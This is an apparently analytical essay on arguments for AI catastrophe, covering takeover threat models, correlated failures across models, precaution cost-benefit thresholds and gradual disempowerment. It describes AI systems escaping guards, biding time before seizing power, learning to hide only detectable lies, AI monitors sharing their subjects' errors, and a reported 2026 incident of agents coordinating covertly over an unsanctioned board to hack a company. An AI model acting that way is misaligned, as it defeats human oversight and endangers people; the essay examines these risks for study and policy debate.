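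However, Carlsmith's doubts are mostly about a future in which the world has prepared well. His best guess is that even a minimal superintelligence could easily hack past the best defences of early 2025, and that several paths to takeover would then become plausible. His case against a decisive advantage therefore depends heavily on other AIs doing defensive work honestly.

### When many AIs could take over together

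This dependence leads to what Carlsmith calls "global vulnerability", in which humanity stays in control only because people successfully restrict what AIs can do, because AIs with a real chance of taking power choose not to, or through some combination of the two. A single AI with a decisive advantage is an extreme case. Carlsmith thinks people may well be able to avoid that case but will find it much harder to avoid global vulnerability altogether.

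Suppose a company uses a hundred AIs to guard one superintelligence. The superintelligence may be unable to escape by itself, but it could if the guards let it. The company has reduced the danger from the superintelligence by relying on the guards' motives.

Some defences don't require this kind of trust. Carlsmith suggests using AIs that don't act as agents or that care only about their immediate task, such as checking a piece of code for hidden weaknesses. Ordinary software and human staff could do some of the work too. Even so, he thinks the default path to superintelligent agents leads to global vulnerability.

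AIs that work together could make takeover easy for the group even if it is impossible for each member. The weak thesis would then be enough again, but its proponents must also explain why all the necessary AIs are misaligned, how they coordinate without people noticing, and why they make a deal with each other instead of with humans. Sharing control also reduces what each AI gains. An AI that values sole control of the world at 1 might value a tenth of it at only 0.1, so it would have no reason to join if good behaviour were worth 0.2. But an AI that needs few resources might value a tenth almost as much as the whole.

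AIs could also go rogue independently. Carlsmith says anyone who expects this has to explain why enough of them would do so at around the same time, since people could otherwise deal with them one by one. A war or disaster might give many AIs a better chance at once, or the first rebellion might encourage others to join. Many AIs might also each take only a little power, in which case the danger would depend much more on how many do so.

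Vulnerability to takeover doesn't make takeover likely. In a footnote, Carlsmith objects to the common assumption that an AI with any real chance of taking over will try unless developers actively prevent it from wanting to. Ordinary training might leave AIs uninterested in a 1% chance of ruling the world if pursuing it would require a lot of lying, stealing and murder. He compares this to doing an experiment next to a supervolcano. The scientists may take great care not to set it off, but it might not have been about to erupt.

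### Evidence about capabilities

Carlsmith's argument shifts much of the burden of proof from what AIs want to what they can do. He suspects that many people dismiss the danger because they doubt that any AI will be able to take over so easily, and that they would worry much more if they accepted that one could.

Anyone who relies on easy takeover to justify a weak claim about motives also has to defend a strong claim about ability, namely that AI systems could take over the world with little risk. Carlsmith's 65% for premise 1 of the 2021 report isn't the probability of that claim, because an APS system can fall far short of that ability. The claim needs a separate and presumably lower probability.

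To estimate how easy takeover would be, we would want to know how well AIs can break into networks defended by slightly weaker AIs, since we may learn little from tests against today's human defenders about the world in which a superintelligence appears. We would also want to know how far the leading developer is ahead of its rivals and whether that lead is growing. If laboratory work and manufacturing stay slow even when AIs do the planning, a takeover would take longer and people would have more chances to notice it. Evidence that several unrelated routes to power are open would matter more than evidence about any one route, because people could close a single route once they knew about it.

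An AI's decision depends on its own estimate of p. An overconfident AI might attempt a takeover too early and fail, which would give people a warning.

Evidence about motives would still count, particularly evidence that an AI objects to the result of a takeover and not only to certain steps. Researchers could look for this on a small scale by forbidding a model to use one method of getting extra access to a computer system while leaving another method open. A model that uses the open method may have learned only to avoid the forbidden step. If the model consistently uses neither method, even when it has no sign that anyone is watching, that would be some evidence that it doesn't want the power.

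## The view that a slight tendency is enough when many systems are deployed

A model that takes forbidden power in only one test out of 1,000 could still be unsafe if companies run a great many copies of it. In the 2021 report, Carlsmith warns that each decision to deploy an AI system might add very little risk, while the small risks from many developers accumulate. He compares this to climate change, where one emitter's choice makes almost no difference. On this view, the argument for catastrophe doesn't require most AI systems, or even many, to pursue power, because a slight tendency might be enough if there are a lot of systems.

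### The chance of at least one failure

Suppose that each of *n* systems has a probability *p* of seeking power in a harmful way. Suppose also that the systems are independent, meaning that one system's behaviour tells us nothing about another's. Each system behaves well with probability 1 − p, so all of them behave well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one fails is therefore:

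P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If *p* is 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% with 100 systems, about 63% with 1,000, and over 99.99% with 10,000. A thousand companies could each decide that a 0.1% risk was acceptable and together make a failure more likely than not.

In practice, *p* would vary between developers. Carlsmith points out that as more of them become able to build APS systems, some will probably be overconfident or care little about harm to others. If 999 careful developers have one system each with a 0.01% chance of failing, and one reckless developer has a system with a 50% chance, the chance of at least one failure is about 55%, and most of it comes from the reckless developer. Having many developers can therefore be dangerous mainly because at least one is more likely to be reckless.

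A "slight" tendency can be rare, with 999 systems having no interest in power and one pursuing it ruthlessly, or mild, with every system taking, for example, a little more computing time or money than it should. The formula is about rare tendencies. It requires the pursuit claim to hold for only one system in a thousand, rather than for a wide range of agents, but it doesn't specify how much power that system would seek.

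### Many agents from few models

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. People's Daily Online's *AIエージェント495万超が稼働中 AIが自ら仕事をこなす時代に* (2026) puts the number already in operation at more than 4.95 million, though any such count depends on what qualifies as one agent.

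These agents run on far fewer models. Nearly all the agents in the *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of prominent products, rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page adds that only the leading labs and Chinese developers run their own models. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* says the survey covers just 30 agents as they stood at the end of 2025, and describes the shared models as potential choke points for the whole system.

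If 1,000 agents came from three models, and copies of a model always behaved alike, there would be only three independent chances of failure. With *p* still at 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure would be 0.3% instead of 63%.

Copies don't always behave alike, because they encounter different situations. So how well the formula works depends on what the 0.1% means. It might mean that a model is known to seek power in one job out of every thousand, in which case running more copies on separate jobs makes a failure more likely. Or it might mean that a forecaster is 99.9% sure that training has removed the tendency completely. Then extra copies hardly matter, since the training either worked for all of them or for none.

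In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith says that copies of a model with the same weights (the numbers it learns in training) are highly correlated in their alignment. He thinks some correlation probably also persists across model versions, generations, and companies that use similar training methods.

### Why correlation makes failure rarer but worse

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared training recipe gives each of 1,000 systems a 1% chance of seeking power, and a 90% chance that it gives them no such tendency. Someone who doesn't know which is true should still put the chance for any one system at 0.1%, since 10% of 1% is 0.1%. But the chance of at least one failure is now

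0.1 × (1 − 0.99^1000) ≈ 0.1

or about 10%. The table compares this with the independent case.

| | Independent systems | Shared recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of failure per system | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 10% |
| Average number of failures, if there are any | 1.6 | 10 |
| Chance of ten or more failures | About one in nine million | About 5% |

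The expected number of failures equals the chance of at least one failure multiplied by the average number when there is at least one. Correlation doesn't change the expected number, which is one in both columns, so if failures happen in fewer possible futures, there must be more of them on average in each of those futures.

If one rogue system could take over the world, correlation cuts the risk to about a sixth. But if people could cope with one or two rogue systems and not with ten at once, correlation raises the risk from negligible to 5%.

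At the extreme, there might be a 0.1% chance that the recipe makes every system seek power and a 99.9% chance that it makes none do so. The average is the same as before, but the chance that any of the 1,000 systems seeks power is now only 0.1%, and adding more systems wouldn't change it.

When systems share a recipe, people can also learn about all of them by watching some. In the example with the 10% chance of a faulty recipe, if the first 300 systems finish their work without a failure, the probability that the recipe is faulty falls to about 0.5%. If one of them does fail, the recipe must be faulty, and the chance of failure for each remaining system rises from 0.1% to 1%. If the systems were independent, one system's failure would not change the estimate for the others.

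But the reassuring part of this calculation assumes that faulty systems fail at a steady rate. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well for a long time after deployment because seizing power isn't yet worth the risk of getting caught. A clean record would then be much weaker evidence that a system is safe.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

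*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on ordinary multiple-choice questions. It compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random from the three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had more options, models agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with about 13% expected by chance.

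Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If this pattern holds, models could become less independent as they improve.

Kim and colleagues also ran a hiring simulation that comes close to testing the at-least-one formula. Language models rated résumés, and each simulated employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interviews would be 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. Some of this agreement is reasonable because some applicants are a poor fit for the job, but applying to 20 employers still gave applicants far fewer than 20 independent chances.

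*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found something similar in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

These are mistakes of knowledge and judgement, which differ from a willingness to seize power. A badly worded question can also mislead every model in the same way, and companies might differ more in how they train models to behave than in how they teach them facts. Still, the results make it hard to assume that models from different companies would fail independently. Anyone who uses the formula with a large *n* needs a reason to make that assumption.

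### Three thresholds behind the word "some"

Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises are both about "some" power-seeking, and a reader can easily run three different events together:

- At least one system misbehaves.
- The total damage passes $1 trillion.
- Humanity permanently loses control.

The next table shows how the number of systems affects each of them if the systems are independent, *p* is 0.1%, and each rogue system does $1 billion of damage.

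| Number of systems | Chance of at least one rogue system | Expected damage | Expected share of systems that are rogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | $1 billion | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | $100 billion | 0.1% |
| 10 million | Almost 100% | $10 trillion | 0.1% |

With several thousand systems, the first event is almost certain. The second takes longer, but the damage adds up to an expected total of $1 trillion at a million systems.

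The third event is different because control depends on how strong the rogue systems are compared with everyone else. Ten million systems would include about 10,000 rogues, but also 9.99 million systems that people could use against them. Deploying more systems increases the expected number of rogues but not their expected share. If anything, a large number of independent systems makes an unusually high share of rogues less likely, just as a long run of coin tosses is less likely than a short one to come up mostly heads.

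Therefore, the more someone relies on small failures across many systems to reach the $1 trillion of damage in premise 4, the lower their probability for premise 5 should be. Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 is conditional on that damage having already happened. The damage would be much stronger evidence of a coming loss of control if a few systems had caused it by defeating serious attempts to stop them than if it were the total of a thousand unrelated thefts and break-ins.

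Rogue systems could still have more power than their share of all systems suggests. Carlsmith suggests that developers who spend less on safety may improve their systems' abilities faster, so the least cautious developers might end up with the most powerful systems. If one system in a thousand were rogue, those rogue systems could then control far more than a thousandth of the available computing power or money. He also notes that the developers with the most talent and resources may be more responsible than average, which would have the opposite effect.

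A mild tendency would have to be very widespread to reach the third threshold, and in that case the formula for the probability of at least one failure would add nothing to the argument.

### When systems act together

A small share of rogue systems would matter more if they could coordinate or recruit others. Carlsmith thinks copies of a misaligned system may be able to share information and work together much better than groups of people can. Copies with the same long-term goal would also not need to divide up what they gained. But he adds that each copy might instead want power for itself, like clones of a psychopathic egoist.

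An incident in July 2026 shows how far from independent real systems' behaviour can be. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a days-long hack of the AI company Hugging Face. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 attacked the company directly.

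If each of 1,200 agents had had an independent 1% chance of joining in, about 12 would have done so, and it would have been practically impossible for 700 to join. These agents had a common origin and could communicate. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that one research prototype, which the company never intended to release, primarily drove the incident.

The incident is good evidence that many agents can coordinate without permission, but weaker evidence that they would coordinate to take over. The agents were all trying to get past a hacking evaluation, so they shared an aim from the start. Agents working for rival companies on unrelated tasks would have less reason to help each other. The incident also doesn't strictly count towards premise 4, which is about deployed systems, though it shows that a system can affect the outside world before anyone decides to deploy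 it.

### One rogue system against many defenders

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, argues that even if the vast majority of superintelligent AIs were aligned, a single rogue might take humanity hostage with a weapon that could kill all organic life. His examples are weapons based on mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules) and machines that copy themselves until their waste heat cooks the Earth. If attack is this much easier than defence, the ratio of well-behaved systems to rogues matters little, because the defenders have to stop every attempt.

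Let *q* be the chance that a rogue system succeeds in taking over. If the attempts are independent, then:

P(takeover) = 1 − (1 − pq)^n

With 1,000 systems and a *p* of 0.1%, the chance of takeover is 63% if every rogue succeeds but only about 1% if one rogue in a hundred does (*q* = 1%). If *q* stays at 1% while the number of systems grows to a million, takeover becomes almost certain. But *q* might fall, because people could use many of the additional systems for defence. If *q* fell by a factor of a thousand as the number of systems grew a thousandfold, the chance of takeover would still be about 1%. More systems make takeover more likely only if *q* falls by a smaller factor than their number grows.

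Harms raises this as a possibility but doesn't try to show that such a weapon would defeat every defence. A system that only occasionally takes too much computing time also wouldn't hold humanity hostage.

Carlsmith lists several advantages that AI systems might have in an armed conflict. They could keep backup copies, they might survive conditions that kill people, and biological weapons wouldn't harm them. People might also not know where to retaliate. People have some advantages too. For example, the world's infrastructure is mostly designed for them. But if making an AI system safe also makes it less capable, people who defend themselves with safe systems will start at a disadvantage.

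Defenders could also act before any attempt was likely to succeed. Bentham's Bulldog, the philosophy blogger Harms was replying to, expects near misses, in which AIs try something deeply harmful before they are strong enough to succeed. Assuming attempts to align the AIs had failed, the blogger gives a 60% chance that people would respond to near misses by shutting them down. Carlsmith agrees that some failures would be easy to correct. If a lab notices that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, it can switch the system off. But it would be much harder to remove a system that had already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers.

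Deploying many systems makes this kind of correction easier. If failures are independent and occur in one system out of a thousand, people should see about ten among the first 10,000 systems, and many of those systems will probably be too weak or too closely watched to do much harm. A shared fault would produce fewer isolated failures, but one clear case could justify withdrawing every copy. That could be very expensive if much of the economy depended on the same model.

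Early failures are less useful if people fix only the behaviour they can see. Carlsmith warns that a system penalised for lying may learn to avoid only the lies that people would detect. More capable systems should also be better at predicting which attempts people would catch. Near misses could therefore become rarer while the underlying fault remained, and people might wrongly conclude that they had solved the problem.

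Using AIs to monitor other AIs has a related weakness. When Kim and colleagues had language models grade other models' answers, the graders systematically overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same answer. The effect was larger for models from the grader's own company. A company could reduce the effect by using another developer's model as the monitor, but probably couldn't eliminate it, because the most accurate models tend to make the same mistakes regardless of who built them.

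## The view that a small probability is enough when the stakes are high

People often take precautions against things they don't expect to happen. Most homeowners who buy fire insurance think their house will never burn down. Insurance is worth buying even when the chance of a fire is low because the possible loss is so large, though the size of the loss doesn't make a fire any more likely.

The number of lives at stake lowers the probability at which precautions against AI become worthwhile, but it isn't evidence that AI systems will seek power, so it can't make the power-seeking premise more probable. Someone might therefore accept a weak form of instrumental convergence, expect no catastrophe, and still want governments to spend money on preventing one.

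### Lives saved in expectation

Gowers acted on this kind of reasoning when he agreed to join the scientific advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up in 2026. He did not know how worried to be about extinction, but he argues that if mathematicians can reduce its probability by 0.1%, their work is surely worth doing, because it would save over eight million lives in expectation.

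An expected number is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The mathematicians would almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survived, but they would have a small chance of saving everyone.

The calculation treats the 0.1% as percentage points, so a 5% risk would fall to 4.9%. If the mathematicians instead removed a thousandth of a 5% risk, it would fall only to 4.995%. With a world population of 8.2 billion, that would save about 410,000 lives in expectation. The strength of the thesis still matters, because nobody can cut a risk by 0.1 percentage points if the whole risk is 0.05%.

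### How probable the catastrophe has to be

Suppose that a measure costs C and removes a fraction r of a risk p of losing L. Its expected benefit is r × p × L, so it is worthwhile if

p > C / (rL)

Doubling the stakes halves the probability needed. Doubling the measure's effectiveness does the same.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, provide a value for L. They consider catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people, which gives each American at least a five in nine chance of dying. They value an American life at $7 million, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, and discount the benefit by 7% a year for ten years. On these assumptions, cutting the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion to Americans alone, so L is about $646 trillion.

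They compare this benefit with the $400 billion cost of a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. AI safety and governance account for at most about $10 billion of that. The table shows what a $10 billion AI measure would be worth at three probabilities of catastrophe within the decade. The readings of instrumental convergence don't imply particular probabilities, so these three are only illustrations.

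| Probability of catastrophe | Benefit if the measure removes 1% of the risk | Benefit if it removes 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (a strong reading) | $323 billion | $3.2 trillion |
| 0.1% (a weak reading) | $6.5 billion | $65 billion |
| 0.001% (a very weak reading) | $65 million | $646 million |

The measure is easily justified on the strong reading, but on the weak reading it is justified only if it is fairly effective. The risk must be at least about 0.15% to justify a measure that removes 1% of it, or about 0.015% if the measure removes 10%.

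Precautions might also be more effective if only a weaker thesis is true. If MIRI is right that superintelligences with the wrong goals generally seek control, $10 billion of research may remove very little of a large risk. But if AI systems would attempt a takeover only when they had a rare fault and an easy opportunity, the risk would be small, and better testing and computer security might remove much of it.

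### Present lives and future generations

These calculations depend very little on people who don't exist yet. Gowers's figure includes only the present population. Shulman and Thornley estimate that Americans alive today would receive about 80% of the $646 billion benefit, or $517 billion, which is still more than their package would cost.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) leaves out future generations. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US economic output per head. In response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, Americans gave up roughly 4% of a year's output.

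Jones's model goes further and implies that it is optimal to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years to reduce a 1% risk of extinction to 0.67%. This looks too high. At current output, it would cost each person about $134,000, but by Jones's own valuation, removing the whole risk is worth only $100,000 per person. If the risk is only 0.1% and Jones's other assumptions stay the same, the optimal amount is zero, so even this very favourable calculation doesn't support spending at every probability.

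Including future generations could raise L enormously. If extinction would prevent a trillion future lives, cutting its probability by one in a billion would save a thousand of them in expectation, compared with about eight of the people alive now. Shulman and Thornley think this argument "overshoots" because it could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for self-sustaining underground colonies, which voters would not accept. They recommend that governments use ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, and argue that this would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

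However, an argument that relies on present lives needs a probability of mass death, and Carlsmith's 5% is not that probability because some of the catastrophes it covers would leave people alive but without control over their future. Shulman and Thornley overlook this difference when they add up the dangers, taking Ord's 10% estimate of existential risk from AI as the chance of an AI disaster that kills at least five billion people. A calculation based on deaths needs a lower figure than Ord's or Carlsmith's, unless disempowerment would nearly always be deadly.

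### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

If L has no upper limit, the threshold can be as low as anyone likes. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In his example, a stranger threatens to use magical powers to kill a vast number of people unless you hand over five dollars. You are almost certain the stranger is lying, but the stranger can always make up for your doubts by naming a bigger number. Someone who wanted money for AI safety could similarly answer every doubt about power-seeking by imagining a larger future population.

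One reply is that a bigger threat need not mean a bigger expected loss. The reference article *Pascal's mugging* quotes the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that the number of people a random person claims to be able to hurt has little correlation with the number who actually get hurt. This helps answer threats from strangers, but it helps less when the stakes come from a large future population that people have independent reasons to expect.

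Philosophers discuss the more general problem under the name "fanaticism". *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) describes it as preferring a tiny probability of arbitrarily large value to a guarantee of a modest amount. Wilkinson's post *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager* gives an example in which you can donate $2,000 either to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria or to speculative research on computing with an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research will probably achieve nothing, but it has a minute chance of producing enormous value.

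Most people would choose the malaria charity. Wilkinson argues that a theory that always avoids fanaticism has worse problems. Suppose you can exchange a guaranteed benefit for a 99% chance of one a million times as large. That seems a good trade, and so does each further trade on the same terms. But after 1,000 trades, you have only about a 0.004% chance of getting anything. To avoid this result, you have to refuse a trade that looks attractive or accept that a series of improvements can leave you worse off. Wilkinson also argues that non-fanatical theories can make our choices depend on remote events that we can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt.

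The argument from present lives doesn't require anyone to settle this dispute, because it caps the loss at about eight billion lives. People's probabilities for AI catastrophe are also much higher than those in a Pascal's mugging. Bentham's Bulldog, for example, puts the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6%. The blogger's post *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* warns against dismissing any risk above about one in 10,000 as a mugging. It notes that nobody calls worrying that the war in Ukraine could turn nuclear a Pascal's wager.

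This is a good reply for governments and large companies. It is less complete for an individual donor, who might face a 5% risk but have only a one in a billion chance of preventing the catastrophe. The post argues that people shouldn't ignore a problem just because each of them is unlikely to make a difference, since together they may make a large one.

### Whether a weak thesis supports a figure of 1%

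The reply depends on the probability estimates being reasonable. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that the public takes such a figure as an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a track record of predicting one. Carlsmith likewise called his original 5% estimate "highly-unstable".

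Gold's objection is a good reason not to treat 10% as a measurement, but it gives no reason to think the true figure is below the threshold for a $10 billion policy. Anyone who opposes the policy because they think the risk is too small is also relying on a rough estimate of its probability.

The usefulness claim can't establish that probability, because it is true both of an AI that would take over at the first opportunity and of one that would never try. The pursuit claim isn't enough either, because taking some extra money or computing power is much less extreme than killing everyone. To reach 1%, someone who accepts only these claims needs further reasons, such as evidence that takeover would be easy or that training sometimes leaves severe faults. Surveys don't provide those reasons. Jones cites one in which the median AI researcher put existential risk from AI at 5% or 10%, depending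 on the question, but this covers AI risk in general, not just power-seeking.

A person could still arrive at 1% by being unsure which reading is true. Suppose you give the catastrophic pursuit claim a probability of 10%. You think the chance of catastrophe is 10% if it is true and 0.1% if it is false. Your overall probability is

(0.1 × 0.1) + (0.9 × 0.001) = 0.0109

or about 1.1%. More than nine tenths of this comes from the possibility that the strong claim is true. You don't believe that claim, but your case for precaution depends on it. If a new argument persuaded you to lower its probability from 10% to 1%, your total would fall to about 0.2%. So criticisms like Thorstad's can matter even to people who never thought the strong claim had been established.

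### What precaution costs

C includes more than research budgets. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day and that a superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left and would have 1,400 if superintelligence went well. Launching it immediately, as opposed to never, therefore raises life expectancy if the risk x of killing everyone satisfies

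(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to about 33%.

The 97% figure depends on measuring success by average life expectancy. By that standard, it would also be right to kill 96% of people at random so that the other 4% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now and leaves the value of future generations for later work.

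Bostrom's daily death toll still shows how harmful delay could be. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived, a delay of about seven weeks would lead to as many deaths as Gowers's reduction of 0.1 percentage points would prevent. A year's delay would lead to about 62 million deaths, so it would have to cut the risk of extinction by roughly 0.76 points to be worthwhile. On these assumptions, someone who puts the risk at 5% could justify a year's delay that brought it down to 4%, but someone who puts it at 0.1% couldn't justify the delay even if it removed the risk completely.

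A small probability may therefore justify research and better security without justifying a long pause. When Bostrom's model includes safety progress over time, the best choice at low initial risk is to launch as soon as possible, unless a delay of a couple of months would bring exceptionally fast progress. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. For example, a pause that only careful developers observed might let careless ones take the lead.

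The risk that AI's benefits could justify also depends on the value of extra wealth. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a planner who acts for everyone and can raise economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year by building AI that might kill everyone immediately. In their preferred case, more wealth eventually adds almost nothing to wellbeing, and the planner accepts a risk of at most about 0.28%. If wellbeing instead rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling adds the same amount, the planner accepts up to about 45%. Bostrom's limit is higher still because he counts extra years of life as the benefit. A 1% risk could therefore be far too high or easily worth taking, depending on what people expect to gain.

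Legal scholars disagree about precaution as well. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes John McGinnis, who sees an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks now, because regulation would slow progress that brings extraordinary benefits. The paper replies that Cass Sunstein, whose work critics of precaution often cite, accepts a large margin of safety when a risk is potentially catastrophic and nobody can determine its probability. Sunstein would still have regulators choose the least costly way to achieve their ends.

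### Thorstad on governance and longtermism

Thorstad wants the argument for existential risk to be as strong as the political concern about it, but the threshold formula suggests that how strong the argument must be depends on the precaution. An argument that leaves the risk at 0.1% could justify a government spending $10 billion on research, if the research was effective enough, but a worldwide ban would need a much stronger argument. A precaution can therefore be justified even if no one has established the catastrophic pursuit claim.

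Many longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, regard AI as the leading existential risk of this century. Thorstad also concludes that if the arguments for that risk are weaker than longtermists believe, it may make more sense to work on poverty, global health, climate change or the harms that AI is already causing.

Even when an AI measure passes a cost-benefit test, the same money might do more good elsewhere. Suppose that $5,000 spent on malaria nets saves one life, and that this price stays the same however many nets people buy. Then $10 billion would save two million lives. If the money instead removed 1% of a 5% risk of extinction, it would save about 4.1 million lives in expectation. If it removed 1% of a 0.1% risk, it would save only about 82,000, and the nets would be more than 20 times better. A longtermist could reverse that result by counting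 future generations, but would then have to answer the objection that the argument justifies too much.

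## Arguments for catastrophe that do not rely on instrumental convergence

Carlsmith's 5% covers only catastrophes that centre on misaligned AI systems seeking power. People might also lose control of their future because companies and governments no longer need them, or because a small group uses obedient AI systems to seize power. Anyone who takes these dangers seriously has to allow for them separately.

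Arguments of this kind need some other reason to expect a catastrophe, such as competition between institutions or human ambition. But several still depend on instrumental convergence at one step, often the one that explains why people couldn't take back control.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI systems. They give two reasons why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People deliberately influence these institutions by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The institutions also depend on human work, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more. About 60% of US GDP goes to paying for labour. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces, and those people can refuse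 orders.

The loss of control would happen roughly as follows:

1. AI systems become better or cheaper than people at almost all work, including making decisions.
2. Companies hand over work and authority to AI systems because rivals that do so grow faster. Governments do the same to keep up with other governments.
3. People lose their wages and the power to withhold their labour. Governments that live on taxes from AI profits have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them.
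4. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. For example, companies spend some of their new wealth on lobbying for looser rules.
5. People end up unable to command meaningful resources or influence what happens, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

The early stages might look like ordinary competition between people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against autonomous AI agents.

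Kulveit and colleagues' best historical evidence comes from "rentier states", whose revenue comes mainly from sources such as oil. These states depend less on their citizens and can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. This supports the third step, but there are exceptions such as Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Oil states also need human soldiers and officials, so nobody has seen how a state would behave if it didn't need people.

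People could lose influence while getting richer. Suppose activity that serves human purposes makes up 90% of an economy and grows by 3% a year, while activity that serves no human purpose makes up the other 10% and grows by 15%. After 50 years, people have more than four times as much as they started with, but their share of the economy has fallen to 3.5%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

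A smaller human share of the economy isn't enough for a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules and take back authority. Their loss of influence is permanent only if they will never have a realistic way to restore it.

### Would the owners lose control too?

Davidson (2025) gives the most detailed objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, and thinks the convincing versions of the argument either rely on misaligned AI or leave some people in power. If human labour becomes worthless, income will go to the owners of capital, who will be human by default. They could have AI systems invest for them, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. Davidson accepts that wealth might become extremely concentrated, but doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading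 states and AI companies would let themselves lose control as well, since truthful AI advisers could warn them. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

In the comments on Davidson's post, Kulveit replied that people can own something on paper without controlling it. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, for example, collects money in the name of a king who has almost no say in how the government spends it. Kulveit expects an institution's AI systems to serve the institution, not the person nominally in charge.

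Another commenter objected that British kings didn't lose their powers through a subtle process. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up much of their remaining power after seeing what happened to those who resisted. If the comparison holds, human leaders would lose power to AI systems through force or the threat of it, which is much closer to an ordinary AI takeover.

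Taxing AI profits may not solve the problem either. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would make people dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. Davidson suggests that the state could instead give everyone a sum to invest and let them spend only the interest, so that it wouldn't have to redistribute money every year. But as Kulveit points out, investors would still need the state to enforce their property rights. People living entirely on investments might not recover from losing them, because they would have no wages with which to rebuild their savings.

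Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out the feedback that would hold it back, so in them society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to respond to what they think AI will do to them, perhaps long before it happens, much as customers who expect a bank to fail rush to withdraw their money. Their response could lead to political movements, serious conflict or a sudden change of direction.

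Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, arguing that a country that limits AI may fall behind countries that don't, and that the more a limit costs, the greater the incentive to get around it. This explains why resistance might fail but doesn't show that it would. Jedlička's criticism therefore gives good reason to doubt that the process would run smoothly to its end, though a violent conflict over AI could itself do enormous harm.

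### Convergence among firms and states

Gradual disempowerment does not require any AI system to seek power, but it does involve companies competing for customers and states competing for military strength. A hospital chain, an arms manufacturer and a film studio have very different aims, but they all need revenue. This looks like instrumental convergence among human institutions rather than machines. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) comes close to making this connection explicit when it describes these scenarios as the result of competition and influence-seeking within social and political systems.

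The usefulness claim is clearly true of institutions, since money and influence help with nearly anything a company or government wants to do. The pursuit claim is also well supported, because people have watched companies and states pursue money and territory for centuries. This evidence doesn't depend on imagining every goal a company could have.

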